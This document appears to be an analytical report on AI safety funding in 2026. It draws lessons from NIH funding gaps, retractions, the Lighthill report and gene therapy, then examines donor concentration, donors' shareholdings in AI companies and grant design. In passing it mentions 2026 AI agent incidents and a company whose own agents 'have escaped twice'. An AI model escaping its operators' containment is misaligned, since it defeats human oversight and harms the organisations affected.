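| Subjects of the new grants | Mainly monitoring, containment and testing of agents | A similar rise across most subjects |
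| Commitments in 2027 | A fall as public attention moves on | Continued growth |

The June budget would be the most useful of these, because it would replace guesses about trends with Coefficient's planned spending. For the companies, the equivalent is a dated list of staff transfers showing who moved to safety work, who had asked for the move and when each person went back. Without the April date, the transfer of Anthropic's 150 engineers would look like one of the biggest responses to incidents that the company didn't discover until July.

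## What happened in other sciences after scandals and funding cuts

AI safety has had about a dozen public setbacks since 2022, and nobody has followed most of the people they affected. Biomedical research has much better data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes thousands of grants a year and records who applied, how reviewers scored each proposal and when the money arrived. Economists have linked these records to people's later jobs and publications.

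### When a grant arrives late

The NIH's standard grant for an independent laboratory, the R01, usually lasts four or five years, after which the lead researcher applies to renew it. Even a successful renewal can arrive late, because Congress hasn't passed a budget or because reviewers wanted a second draft. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses these delays to measure what happens to a lab's staff when its funding is interrupted.

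The study covered only grants that the NIH eventually renewed, so every lab in it was good enough to keep its funding. About a fifth of the renewals came at least 30 days late, and half of those gaps lasted 88 days or more. The researchers compared staff in labs with late renewals to staff in labs whose money came on time, both before and after the old grant ran out. If the two groups' careers followed similar trends beforehand and only the delayed group's changed afterward, the delay is the likely cause.

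The interrupted labs had published slightly more than the others beforehand, so they don't look weaker in a way that would skew this comparison. Each extra draft of a proposal raised the chance of a gap by 12 percentage points, but the main results held when the researchers controlled for the number of drafts.

About 4,200 people in the study worked in 600 labs that relied on a single R01 grant. After an interruption in funding, they were 3 percentage points more likely to disappear from American employment records, a rise of about 40%. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6 points among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, while professors kept their jobs. About half of those who disappeared from the records seem to have left the country permanently, and most of the group published less than before. People who stayed in American jobs earned about 20% less than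 colleagues whose funding never stopped.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. Staff don't know during a gap whether the money will come in two months or never, so they have a reason to look for other work at once. One lead researcher told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had moved to a new job by the time the grant came through.

In labs with more than one R01, an interruption had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings. The typical one-grant lab spent about $13,900 a month on pay, so it would have needed only roughly $40,000 to cover an 88-day gap. Universities sometimes help, but the researchers heard that universities prefer to pay for one-off purchases such as equipment.

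The result probably applies to AI safety. A small nonprofit with one donor is in much the same position as a lab with one R01, as were the Future Fund grantees still waiting for promised money when FTX failed. The main difference is what people can earn elsewhere. Biomedical staff who lost their jobs usually took a pay cut, which gave them a reason to try to stay. A machine learning engineer can often double their salary by joining an AI company, so a funding gap of the same length might drive out more people, and fewer of them would come back. Employment records would also miss this loss, because the engineer's move would look like a success.

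### Rejected applicants and the survivor problem

The effects of a rejection are harder to measure than those of a delay, because rejected applicants usually differ from successful ones. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) avoids this problem by studying 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health between 1990 and 2005, and 561 who narrowly won them. The grants were worth $1.3 million on average over five years.

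Reviewers' scores decide most NIH grants, and applicants can't control whether they land just above or just below the cutoff, so funding near it is close to random. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff matched on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including earlier publications and the standing of their universities. The NIH sometimes funds a proposal below the cutoff or rejects one above it, so the researchers also ran a comparison that grouped applicants by which side they scored on, whether or not they were funded. This kept any special treatment by officials out of the comparison.

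Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised a junior scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by about 13 percentage points. Some of those who disappeared may have found funding elsewhere, but many probably left research.

The researchers who stayed published as many papers as the narrow winners, despite receiving an average of $290,000 less from the NIH in the first five years. In that period, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the winners. Wang and colleagues concluded that early failure had probably made those who stayed better scientists.

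That conclusion depends on which researchers applied again. Suppose the funded researchers and the near misses each start as a group of 50 strong researchers and 50 weaker ones, and nobody's ability changes. Funded researchers have little reason to leave, so 80 of them apply again, 40 strong and 40 weaker. Near misses try again mainly if their recent work has gone well, so 70 of them apply again, including all 50 strong researchers but only 20 weaker ones. Strong researchers now make up 71% of the remaining near misses but 50% of the remaining funded researchers, so the near misses look better even though rejection improved nobody.

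Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by removing winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until both groups had the same proportion left. The near misses were still ahead. But the correction can fail. In the invented example, removing ten weak winners leaves 40 strong and 30 weak, or 57% strong, still well below 71%.

A larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, suggests that this is what happened. It covers nearly 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Narrowly rejected researchers who applied again got more citations for papers from the years between their two applications. But this advantage disappeared when the analysis included everyone who had come close to the funding cutoff, whether or not they reapplied. One public reviewer thought that the first result came from only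 one of the six funders. The study is an unrevised preprint, so its details may change.

For AI safety, the finding about rejected researchers leaving deserves more weight than the one about failure building character, which should not be taken seriously. A rejected biomedical researcher can revise the proposal and submit it to different reviewers a few months later. AI safety has few donors, so the same person may read the second proposal, and an applicant rejected by the largest funder may have few other places to apply. However, a rejected AI safety researcher may find a well-paid company job in the same subject, which few junior biologists can count on. A large AI safety funder that ranks its applicants could run the same test by tracking everyone who scored just above or just below its cutoff.

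### What a retraction does to neighbouring research

A scandal can also hurt people who had no part in it. When a journal retracts a paper, other scientists may avoid the whole subject. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) measured this using 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and about 60,000 earlier papers by other people on the same topics.

They found these related papers using the keywords that professional indexers give to each article. They then compared each related paper with the articles printed immediately before and after it in the same journal issue. Suppose a related paper's citations fall from 10 a year to 8 after the retraction, while its neighbours' fall from 10 to 8.5 because articles are cited less as they age. The retraction then accounts for the difference between 8 and 8.5, a loss of about 6%.

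The real average loss was also about 6%, and the retracted papers themselves lost 69%. How much related papers lost depended heavily on what had gone wrong.

| Reason for the retraction | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| Plagiarism, double printing or another fault that left the results sound | No detectable change |
| Doubts about the results, such as a failed replication | Down 8.7% |
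| Results invalid because of an honest mistake | No detectable change |
| Results invalid because of deliberate deception | Down 7.8% |

New work on these topics fell much further. Where the retracted results were invalid, other scientists published about 27% fewer new papers a year on those topics than on comparison topics, and NIH funding fell by about 74%. The funding figure includes only grants that led to a paper on the topic within three years, so if a scientist kept a grant but moved to a safer subject, it counts as a loss even though the NIH cut nothing. The losses kept growing for years, with no sign of recovery.

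Part of this decline could be sensible, since a fraud may reveal that an idea never worked. The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön faked results for transistors made from organic materials, and later attempts suggested that his materials couldn't do what he claimed. But Azoulay and colleagues think embarrassment also played a part, because university scientists cited the related papers less while scientists at companies cited them about as often as before. A company trying to develop a drug has less reason to care whether a topic is respectable.

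After journals retracted the South Korean biologist Woo-Suk Hwang's fraudulent work on human embryonic stem cells, his government reduced funding for stem cell research for five years, and some researchers left the field. In late 2007, a Harvard team showed that some of his lesser claims contained a useful insight into another way of producing the cells.

Each topic in the study includes only about 60 earlier papers, so the results apply better to a single method, such as sparse autoencoders, than to AI safety as a whole. DeepMind's disappointing test of that method was an honest negative result, which on this evidence should do little harm to related work. FTX's fraud didn't make the research it funded any less sound, so it is closer to plagiarism than to faked data. Plagiarism did no measurable harm to related papers, but it affects one topic, whereas FTX's money and name had spread across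 a whole field.

Company scientists' indifference to scandal is mildly good news for AI safety, which has rich private employers. Those companies will probably keep using an alignment method that works, whatever its reputation. But the biomedical companies hoped for something to sell, and a theory of how to control future systems may have no buyer. Work on it would depend on universities and donors, who are more sensitive to scandal. The NIH also spreads its decisions over many reviewers, while a few AI safety donors could all lose interest in a topic after a single week of bad news.

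### British and American AI research after the Lighthill report

AI research itself lost much of its public funding in the 1970s. In Britain, most of the money came from the Science Research Council, which had helped set up a department for machine intelligence at Edinburgh in the 1960s. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), by the early 1970s the council worried that the field wasn't delivering what it had promised. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main centres, were also asking for expensive American computers.

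The council asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent view. McCarthy noted in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and cited many authors but no specific papers. The council presented his distance from the field as a guarantee of fairness, though the Royal Society says his independence is debated.

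In his 1973 report, Lighthill approved of using computers for practical automation and for studying the brain, but he thought the work meant to connect the two, including general-purpose robots, had largely failed. His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities grows too fast. A program that considers 10 options at each step has 100,000 sequences to search after five steps and 10 billion after ten. McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, replied that AI researchers had known about this problem from the start.

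The council then reduced its support, and Edinburgh's work on robots suffered most. Research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex on university salaries and smaller grants. Some researchers left the country. Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh and later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, moved to the United States after he had trouble finding funding in Britain.

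Large-scale funding returned in 1983, ten years after the report, through the Alvey programme. The programme was worth about £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest, although AI was only one of its subjects. The government acted because it was afraid of Japan, which had announced a national project to build a new generation of intelligent computers, and not because it had decided that Lighthill was wrong. The Japanese project relied on logic programming, which Edinburgh researchers had helped to develop, partly during the years of low funding.

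In the United States, the decline had begun before the Lighthill report. A 1969 law required the Defense Department to fund only research with a clear military use, and the agency now called DARPA became less willing to support open-ended AI projects. A five-year speech-understanding programme, costing about $3 million a year, ended in 1976. One of its systems, at Carnegie Mellon University, had roughly met the original targets, but DARPA did not fund a successor for years.

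American researchers had more sources of funding. DARPA continued to support the main laboratories under tighter control, the NIH paid for medical AI at Stanford, and by 1980 companies were buying programs that imitated human experts. In 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on AI and the hardware to run it. AI funding shrank again on both sides of the Atlantic by the end of the 1980s.

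A comparison with the United States can't show that Lighthill caused the difference, because the two countries differed in too many other ways. The council also had doubts before his report, so it might have made cuts without it.

A few people decide how most of the independent money for AI safety is spent, as was the case for British AI in 1973. If the largest donor commissioned a review from a sceptical outsider and accepted the findings, funding could fall just as quickly. Private employers would now make up for far more of the loss than they could have then. They would probably protect research with a practical use, as companies did around 1980, and leave theorists to find other work. Fear of a foreign rival also helped revive British AI, but it might not help safety research today, because governments afraid of losing an AI race may prefer to spend on faster development.

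### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disease, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania on 17 September 1999. Four days earlier, doctors had given him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed. Investigators found that the team had failed to report earlier side effects promptly. James Wilson, who ran the university's gene therapy institute, held shares in a company that stood to benefit from the research.

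The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped the university's gene therapy trials in January 2000, and Wilson stepped down as director in 2002. In 2005 the university and a Washington children's hospital together paid about $1 million to settle the government's claims. Wilson agreed to limits on his role in human trials that lasted until 2010.

Researchers elsewhere continued, and within a year of Gelsinger's death a French team reported gene therapy's first clear success, in babies born without a working immune system. Then some of the children developed leukaemia because the virus used to deliver the gene had inserted it in a dangerous place. In January 2003 the FDA paused more than two dozen American trials that used similar viruses. The field's slow recovery therefore reflects at least two disasters, Gelsinger's death and the leukaemia cases.

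Much of the money that kept gene therapy research going came from organisations with their own reasons to continue. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid Wilson's laboratory to look for safer viruses, and the laboratory found several. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia supported treatments for inherited diseases when companies were wary, and in 2013 it invested $50 million in a new company, Spark Therapeutics. Spark's treatment for a form of inherited blindness won American approval in December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died. In 2018 Novartis paid $8.7 billion for the developer of a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. That therapy uses a virus from Wilson's laboratory.

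The scandal accounts for only part of those 18 years. Gene therapy had no approved product in 1999, and the virus that killed Gelsinger was poorly suited to treating inherited disease, so researchers would have needed something better even without the scandal. Like DeepMind's interpretability team, they changed their methods and kept working on the problem.

Rich private funders clearly helped, and AI safety has those. But gene therapy also had a regulator that could stop a trial and set the conditions for restarting it. When OpenAI or Anthropic pauses work after an incident, the company mostly sets its own conditions for resuming. Patients' families also wanted gene therapy to succeed and would have noticed if it had disappeared, whereas no group is waiting for an alignment method in quite that way.

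### How public attention rises and fades

An accident can also bring a field money while people are frightened. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about pollution and other public problems, the economist Anthony Downs explained why the fright tends to wear off. At first only experts worry about a problem, although it may already be serious. Then a dramatic event alarms everyone else, and politicians promise to solve the problem quickly. Once people learn how much a solution would cost and which comforts they would have to give up, some become discouraged and others bored. Eventually another problem replaces it in the news.

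In Downs's account, concern doesn't fall all the way back to its earlier level, because the agencies and programmes created at the peak often continue. For example, in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American electricity companies set up an institute to inspect one another's nuclear plants. It still inspects them, long after most people stopped thinking about the accident.

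Downs expected this cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and stop being exciting to watch. The AI agent incidents of 2026 meet the first two conditions, since they harmed a small number of organisations while millions of people used products from the same companies. The third is less certain, because each new model might do something that makes the news.

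In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher compared the number of flood insurance policies in American communities before and after large regional floods. Purchases rose by about 9% in the year after a flood, then declined steadily and were back to normal within about ten years. They rose by a third as much in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, where people had mostly just seen the news. This is only indirect evidence about safety budgets, because floods aren't industrial accidents and insurance pays for damage without preventing it, but it tests Downs's idea with spending instead of newspaper coverage.

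By contrast, the losses in the retraction study grew for years after most people must have forgotten the scandal. This may be because scientists who leave a topic build careers elsewhere, whereas a household that buys insurance out of fear can later let it lapse. If AI safety works the same way, money that arrives after an incident could disappear within a few years, while people who leave after a scandal would not come back.

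Downs was writing about voters, but AI safety depends heavily on a few donors who were worried before the public was. Most of the 2026 rise in funding would probably have happened without the incidents, so funding needn't fall when news coverage fades. Government institutes are more vulnerable when public attention fades, because legislators have to renew their budgets. Company spending could fall if customers stop asking about safety after a quiet year, but a company whose own agents have escaped twice has reasons to worry that don't depend on the news.

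## Donor concentration and the design of grants

In the study of NIH grants, a biomedical lab with two large grants could keep its staff when one lapsed for a while. AI safety organisations find it hard to secure similar backup funding because a single funder supplies most of the field's philanthropic money.

### How much depends on Coefficient Giving

Manifund lists what 13 funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what it expects them to give in 2026. The list leaves out governments and the safety teams inside AI companies.

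| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026 (expected) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72.2% | $1,000 million | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | 10.6% | $200 million | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | 5.3% | $100 million | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | Not listed | – | $100 million | 5.4% |
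| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6.2% | $64 million | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $45 million | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | 2.6% | $40 million | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 1.8% | $20 million | 1.1% |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | 1.3% | $33 million | 1.8% |
| Total | $566 million | | $1,852 million | |

Economists measure this kind of dependence with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

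H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 for a field with one funder and 0.1 for a field with ten equal funders. For 2025 it is 0.54, of which Coefficient accounts for 0.52 (0.722²) and the other seven funders that gave anything account for 0.02. For 2026 it is 0.33. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same index, which is just under two for 2025 and about three for 2026.

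If Coefficient had stopped giving in 2025, $157 million would have remained, or 28% of the total. In 2026, $852 million would remain, or 46%. That is more than all the listed funders gave in 2025, but organisations have hired people based on the larger total, and the other funders would have to more than double their giving to replace Coefficient's. A grantee that lost Coefficient's funding would also have trouble getting much of the remaining money. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work.

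The fall in Coefficient's share from 72% to 54% is uncertain because the 2026 figures are largely forecasts. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. If every other funder gave half of what Manifund expects, Coefficient's share would be 70%. The 2025 share is more certain, because replacing Manifund's total for Coefficient's AI safety funding that year with Coefficient's own lower total of $351 million only reduces the share to 69%.

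Even a funder's forecasts of its own giving are unreliable. In March 2026, Alexander Berger warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organization's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September, Coefficient expected it to nearly triple.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal charity, thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They don't yet seem to have acted on that lesson in AI safety.

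### One donor behind several funds

The index treats each fund as independent, although Dustin Moskovitz finances more than one of them. He is Coefficient's main donor and is also providing $29.0 million (46%) of the $63.1 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest. Moskovitz also tentatively offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding these sums to Coefficient's gives a share of about 56% and an index of 0.35.

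The correction is small for the field but can be large for a grantee. Suppose a research group's only income is $1 million from Coefficient and $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It appears to depend on each for half its income. But if Moskovitz pays for all of the first grant and 46% of the second, the group would lose 73% of its income if he stopped giving.

The correction can also go too far, because Coefficient has donors other than Moskovitz. In 2025 they provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it gave to all causes. If they supplied a fifth of its AI money in 2026, Moskovitz's share of the field's funding would be about 45%, but Coefficient's staff would still choose where all of Coefficient's money went. Moskovitz's share is therefore the relevant figure for a grantee worried that he will go bankrupt, and Coefficient's is more relevant if the worry is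 that its staff's preferences will change.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can, so they don't plan to fund the field forever. Forbes India's *Change agents*, which reported their plan in November 2025, valued the fortune at $11 billion, plus roughly $10 billion already in their foundation, Good Ventures. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that Coefficient and Good Ventures would spend an average of $1.75 billion a year on global health in those two years. If the couple paid for all of that and for $1 billion a year of AI safety work, they would spend about 13% of the $21 billion each year. By the formula Open Philanthropy used in 2023, with a 5% return, the money would last about ten years, or six if it first lost a third of its value.

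The estimate leaves out their donor-advised funds, their other causes and any growth in their wealth since 2025. Still, it suggests that organisations planning for the 2030s need other donors even if nothing goes wrong.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

The OpenAI Foundation is the most important new funder on the list and the hardest to assess. Manifund's $250 million figure is an estimate. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November it hadn't published a list of them, so outsiders couldn't tell how much would go to AI safety research. Without the foundation's money, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 would be 62% and the index would be 0.42.

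The foundation also planned to approve more than $1 billion in grant agreements across all its programmes within a year. By late September it had approved over $750 million, roughly four times what it had paid out.

The AI resilience team has three publicly named members. If they managed the whole $250 million, each would oversee about $83 million, compared with about $13 million for each of the 75 people Manifund counts at Coefficient. The foundation is hiring, partly from other funders. Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences for the foundation in July. By November, Schmidt hadn't named a successor to run its AI safety programme or announced winners from any of its three 2026 calls for proposals, although decisions on two were due in the summer. The delays may be unrelated to his departure, but a new funder can take grantmakers from existing funders even as it adds money to the field.

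### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Several large donors hold shares in the companies that safety researchers worry about. Tallinn bought his partly to influence those companies. In a 2023 interview, Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and that the plan had failed. The investment did succeed financially. He put about $60 million into Anthropic, and *Forbes* estimates that he now owns 1.15% of it, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* notes that his exact stake isn't public.

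Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated what that promise was worth in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so some of the reporting on these fortunes also depends on Coefficient's funding.

| Holder | Holding | Estimated value |
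|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | About 1.15% of Anthropic | $11.1 billion in May 2026, and $15.6 billion at November's offer price |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Anthropic shares, which they moved to a nonprofit in 2025 | $500 million in November 2025 |
| Anthropic's seven founders | The 80% of their shares promised to charity | $37.8 billion in early 2026, and $112 billion at the offer price |
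| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, under a company plan | $75 billion at the offer price |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | Part of a combined estimate of $370 billion |

The combined estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, and also covers Anthropic's founders and employees. If the owners gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Only part of that would go to AI safety, as KSL mentions donors' interest in global health, animal welfare and a savings programme for American children.

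These values can change within days. Anthropic's shares began trading at $111.50 on 19 November 2026, making Tallinn's stake worth about $21 billion, according to Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna*. Five days later they briefly traded below the $83 offer price, cutting the stake's value by more than $5 billion.

The Herfindahl index can miss this danger. Suppose four funders each give AI safety $250 million a year. The index is 0.25, and losing any one of them would cut the field's income by a quarter. Suppose also that three of the four hold all their wealth in AI shares and give away a fixed percentage of it each year. If AI shares fall by 60%, each of the three cuts its giving from $250 million to $100 million. The field's income falls from $1 billion to $550 million, a loss of 45%, although no donor has failed or lost interest.

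How closely real donors resemble the three in the example depends on how much of their wealth they give. Tallinn's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round and his conditional $10 million for Lightcone Commons come to about $44 million, or 0.3% of his Anthropic stake at the offer price. If the stake fell 60%, it would still cover about 140 years of such gifts. He probably isn't funding these gifts with the shares, because Anthropic has barred some large shareholders from selling for up to a year.

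A fall in AI shares would therefore threaten the donations organisations hope to receive more than those Tallinn makes now. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. An organisation that hires 20 people in January because it expects gifts from these employees in June is taking a risk on the share price, even if it owns no shares itself.

Moskovitz and Tuna are less directly exposed. They own no part of OpenAI, and their Anthropic stake was a small part of their wealth in 2025. But most of the money behind Coefficient came from Facebook, now Meta, which is spending heavily on AI. Investors who lose faith in AI could sell Meta's shares too. A fall in Meta's share price reduced Open Philanthropy's capital before it raised its funding bar in 2022.

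TNW argues that a fall in AI valuations would cut the budget for checking AI systems just as the need for checking grew. That would be true if a serious accident had frightened investors. But if valuations fell because new models were not improving, researchers might have more time, and a smaller budget would do less harm.

### Coefficient's rule on equity

Investing in AI companies can also give a funder a reason to want them to succeed. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would donate all the shares they get from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys mosquito nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work credibly independent.

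Suppose Coefficient invests $10 million in a company that sells tests for AI models, then funds a campaign for a law that would require such tests. If the law raised the stake's value to $50 million, critics could reasonably ask whether Coefficient had wanted safer AI or a better return. Under the rule, the $50 million would pay for mosquito nets.

The charity bears the risk in exchange. It has warned its supporters that the gift won't produce cash for some time. Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The arrangement also has a drawback for AI safety, because Coefficient can't use the returns from a successful investment to fund the next one.

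The rule addresses conflicts of interest in new investments but doesn't protect grantees from a fall in the main donor's wealth. The words "by default" also allow exceptions. Moskovitz and Tuna separately moved their older Anthropic stake to a nonprofit they haven't named. Tuna has said that any significant return will go back into philanthropy, but outsiders can't check how much of it reaches AI safety.

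Astralis goes further and refuses donations from major AI companies and their employees. This does more to protect its independence than its income, because donors with ordinary stock portfolios still own a good deal of Nvidia and Microsoft and could have less to give if those shares fell.

### Multi-year grants, reserves and bridge grants

A grantee can prepare for the loss of a donor by securing longer grants. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, received a three-year grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. A multi-year grant lets an organisation offer staff longer contracts, and the funder doesn't have to investigate the same group every year.

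The later payments of a multi-year grant are only promises. Bankman-Fried's foundation, for example, put two of its three payments to ProPublica on hold. Multi-year grants can also all end at once. If an organisation's whole budget comes from three equal three-year grants that start in the same month, it will need to renew all of them three years later, possibly during a crisis. If the grants start a year apart, no more than a third of its income comes up for renewal in any year. A small organisation can rarely choose its grant dates, but funders could agree to stagger them.

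Reserves protect a grantee better, because the money is already in its bank account. But they run out sooner when an organisation grows. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the nonprofit's plan to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If such growth doubles an organisation's monthly costs, reserves that would have covered six months cover only three. Many AI safety groups have been growing at roughly that rate, so their reserves may protect them less than they did two years ago.

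Donors may also be reluctant to pay for reserves. If every recipient of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 kept half a year's income in the bank, more than $900 million would sit unused while other projects lacked funding. Funders could get much of the benefit at a lower cost by giving reserves to small organisations with a single donor, which resemble the one-grant labs in the NIH study, and leaving larger groups with several donors to build their own.

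A bridge grant covers the time between one source of money and the next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's bridge grants, called Speculation Grants, help people who can't wait for its main round, which took more than five months in 2026 from the application deadline to the recommendations. Around 40 people each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away, and their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. A Speculation Grant also guarantees a place in the next main round, and more than 95% of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants. The 40 people therefore decide who gets help now and who gets a serious chance at the larger grants from the main round.

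Lightcone Commons lets some of its advisers make immediate grants, then repays them from the next round's first allocation to the same project. This works well for projects that the round later supports. If the round gives a project nothing, the adviser cannot be repaid this way, so advisers have a reason to avoid the unusual projects that most need someone to take a chance on them. A bridge grant may also not be followed by further funding, as happened to the researcher whose recommendation the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew in October.

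### Regranting, several evaluators and pooled funds

Other designs, such as regranting, spread decisions among more people. Regranting helps when a funder's staff don't know a subject or are too busy to answer an application. On Manifund's platform, for example, the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads a $500,000 fund that aims to decide within a week. It had given $140,000 to five projects by late September. Regranting protects applicants from one person's bad judgement, but the regrantors still depend on whoever supplies their budgets. When FTX failed, the Future Fund's regrantors lost their budgets too.

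Using several evaluators has a similar limit. The head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process wrote that the fund's 2026 round, which had 12 evaluators, had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some of them. Some of the grants they had recommended also didn't go ahead. Donors and organisers can therefore overrule the evaluators. This may sometimes be wise, but it leaves applicants less protected than the number of evaluators suggests.

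The fund has since asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants, and corrected earlier messages that had wrongly described them as having a veto. It has named four of the nine, including FAR.AI, which it also funds. An adviser that is also a grantee knows the field well but may be judging its competitors.

Some evaluators also work with more than one funder. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, a source of small grants, and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons. Caleb Parikh advises the fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons. An applicant whom both funders reject may therefore not have received two independent opinions. Funders could reduce this problem by recording who has assessed a project and giving it to different people the next time.

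Pooled funds combine several donors' money, so one donor's departure needn't end the fund. They work best when no donor dominates, which Astralis says is true of its own. But donors sometimes make their gifts depend on each other. Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that others also gave $10 million. If the others had offered exactly that amount and one had then withdrawn $2 million, the condition would have failed and the fund could have lost $12 million. In practice the fund attracted far more than it needed, and the condition probably helped. But the same arrangement could make a shortage worse in a bad year.

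A fund can have many donors and still depend on one employee. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time-equivalent employee. If that person fell ill, grantees might wait months for money that several donors were willing to give.

### Fast small grants

Small grants can keep someone in the field at little cost. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid" grants averaging about $3,000, and it took five days on average to decide on them. It had also made 95 grants averaging about $59,000, usually within two weeks, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. The larger grants could fund several months of work after someone loses a job, but $3,000 would barely cover a month's rent and food in San Francisco.

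BlueDot is fast, but it isn't independent of the main funder. Besides its three-year grant, it receives money from Coefficient to support the career transition programme it took over from Coefficient. An applicant who lost a Coefficient grant and turned to BlueDot might be asking for the same donor's money.

Smaller donors can help but can't meet the demand on their own. A project called grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million from one donor in 2026. It received 581 applications and funded 33, or about 6%. Manifund, which hosts the project, knew of no second round as of November, and applicants can't plan careers around a fund that may run only once.

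### Small funds that shrank while the total grew

The Long-Term Future Fund was in decline well before it closed. It made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024, mostly to individuals and new projects, but only 20 in 2025.

The fund had about $3.7 million left when EA Funds closed it in August 2026, three times what it had granted in all of 2025, so a shortage of donations can't fully explain the closure. Its outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. The fund had donors and many applicants, but it had become much less able to get the donors' money to the applicants.

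About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and $0.9 million to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head, which the old one lacked, and is raising more money. None of its grants had appeared in the public database by 1 November, although the database didn't yet cover the months since its launch.

BlueDot has more than replaced the Long-Term Future Fund's earlier spending, with about $9 million of grants in 2026. But in 2025, when the fund nearly stopped making grants, BlueDot gave away less than $10,000. Manifund's platform gave about $6 million that year, so small projects still had some help, but a researcher who ran out of money in mid-2025 had far fewer places to apply than one who ran out a year earlier or later.

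The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, is also winding down. It began in October 2023 with just over $10 million, made most of its grants in 2024 and 2025, and had announced no new ones in 2026 as of November. The nonprofit that first ran the fund has closed, so the Forum now manages it directly and plans to spend what remains on a few urgent, narrow projects. The AI companies became much more valuable over those three years, so the fund's wind-down is a small reason to doubt that AI wealth will fund outside safety research unless someone arranges it.

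In January 2026, FAR.AI named the AI Safety Fund as one of its five principal supporters and argued that having several funders would help it survive changes in the funding environment. Two of the other supporters are Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which now gets nearly half the money for its main round from Coefficient's main donor. FAR.AI is still better protected than a group with one funder, but its list of backers has become less diverse even though the number of names on it hasn't changed.

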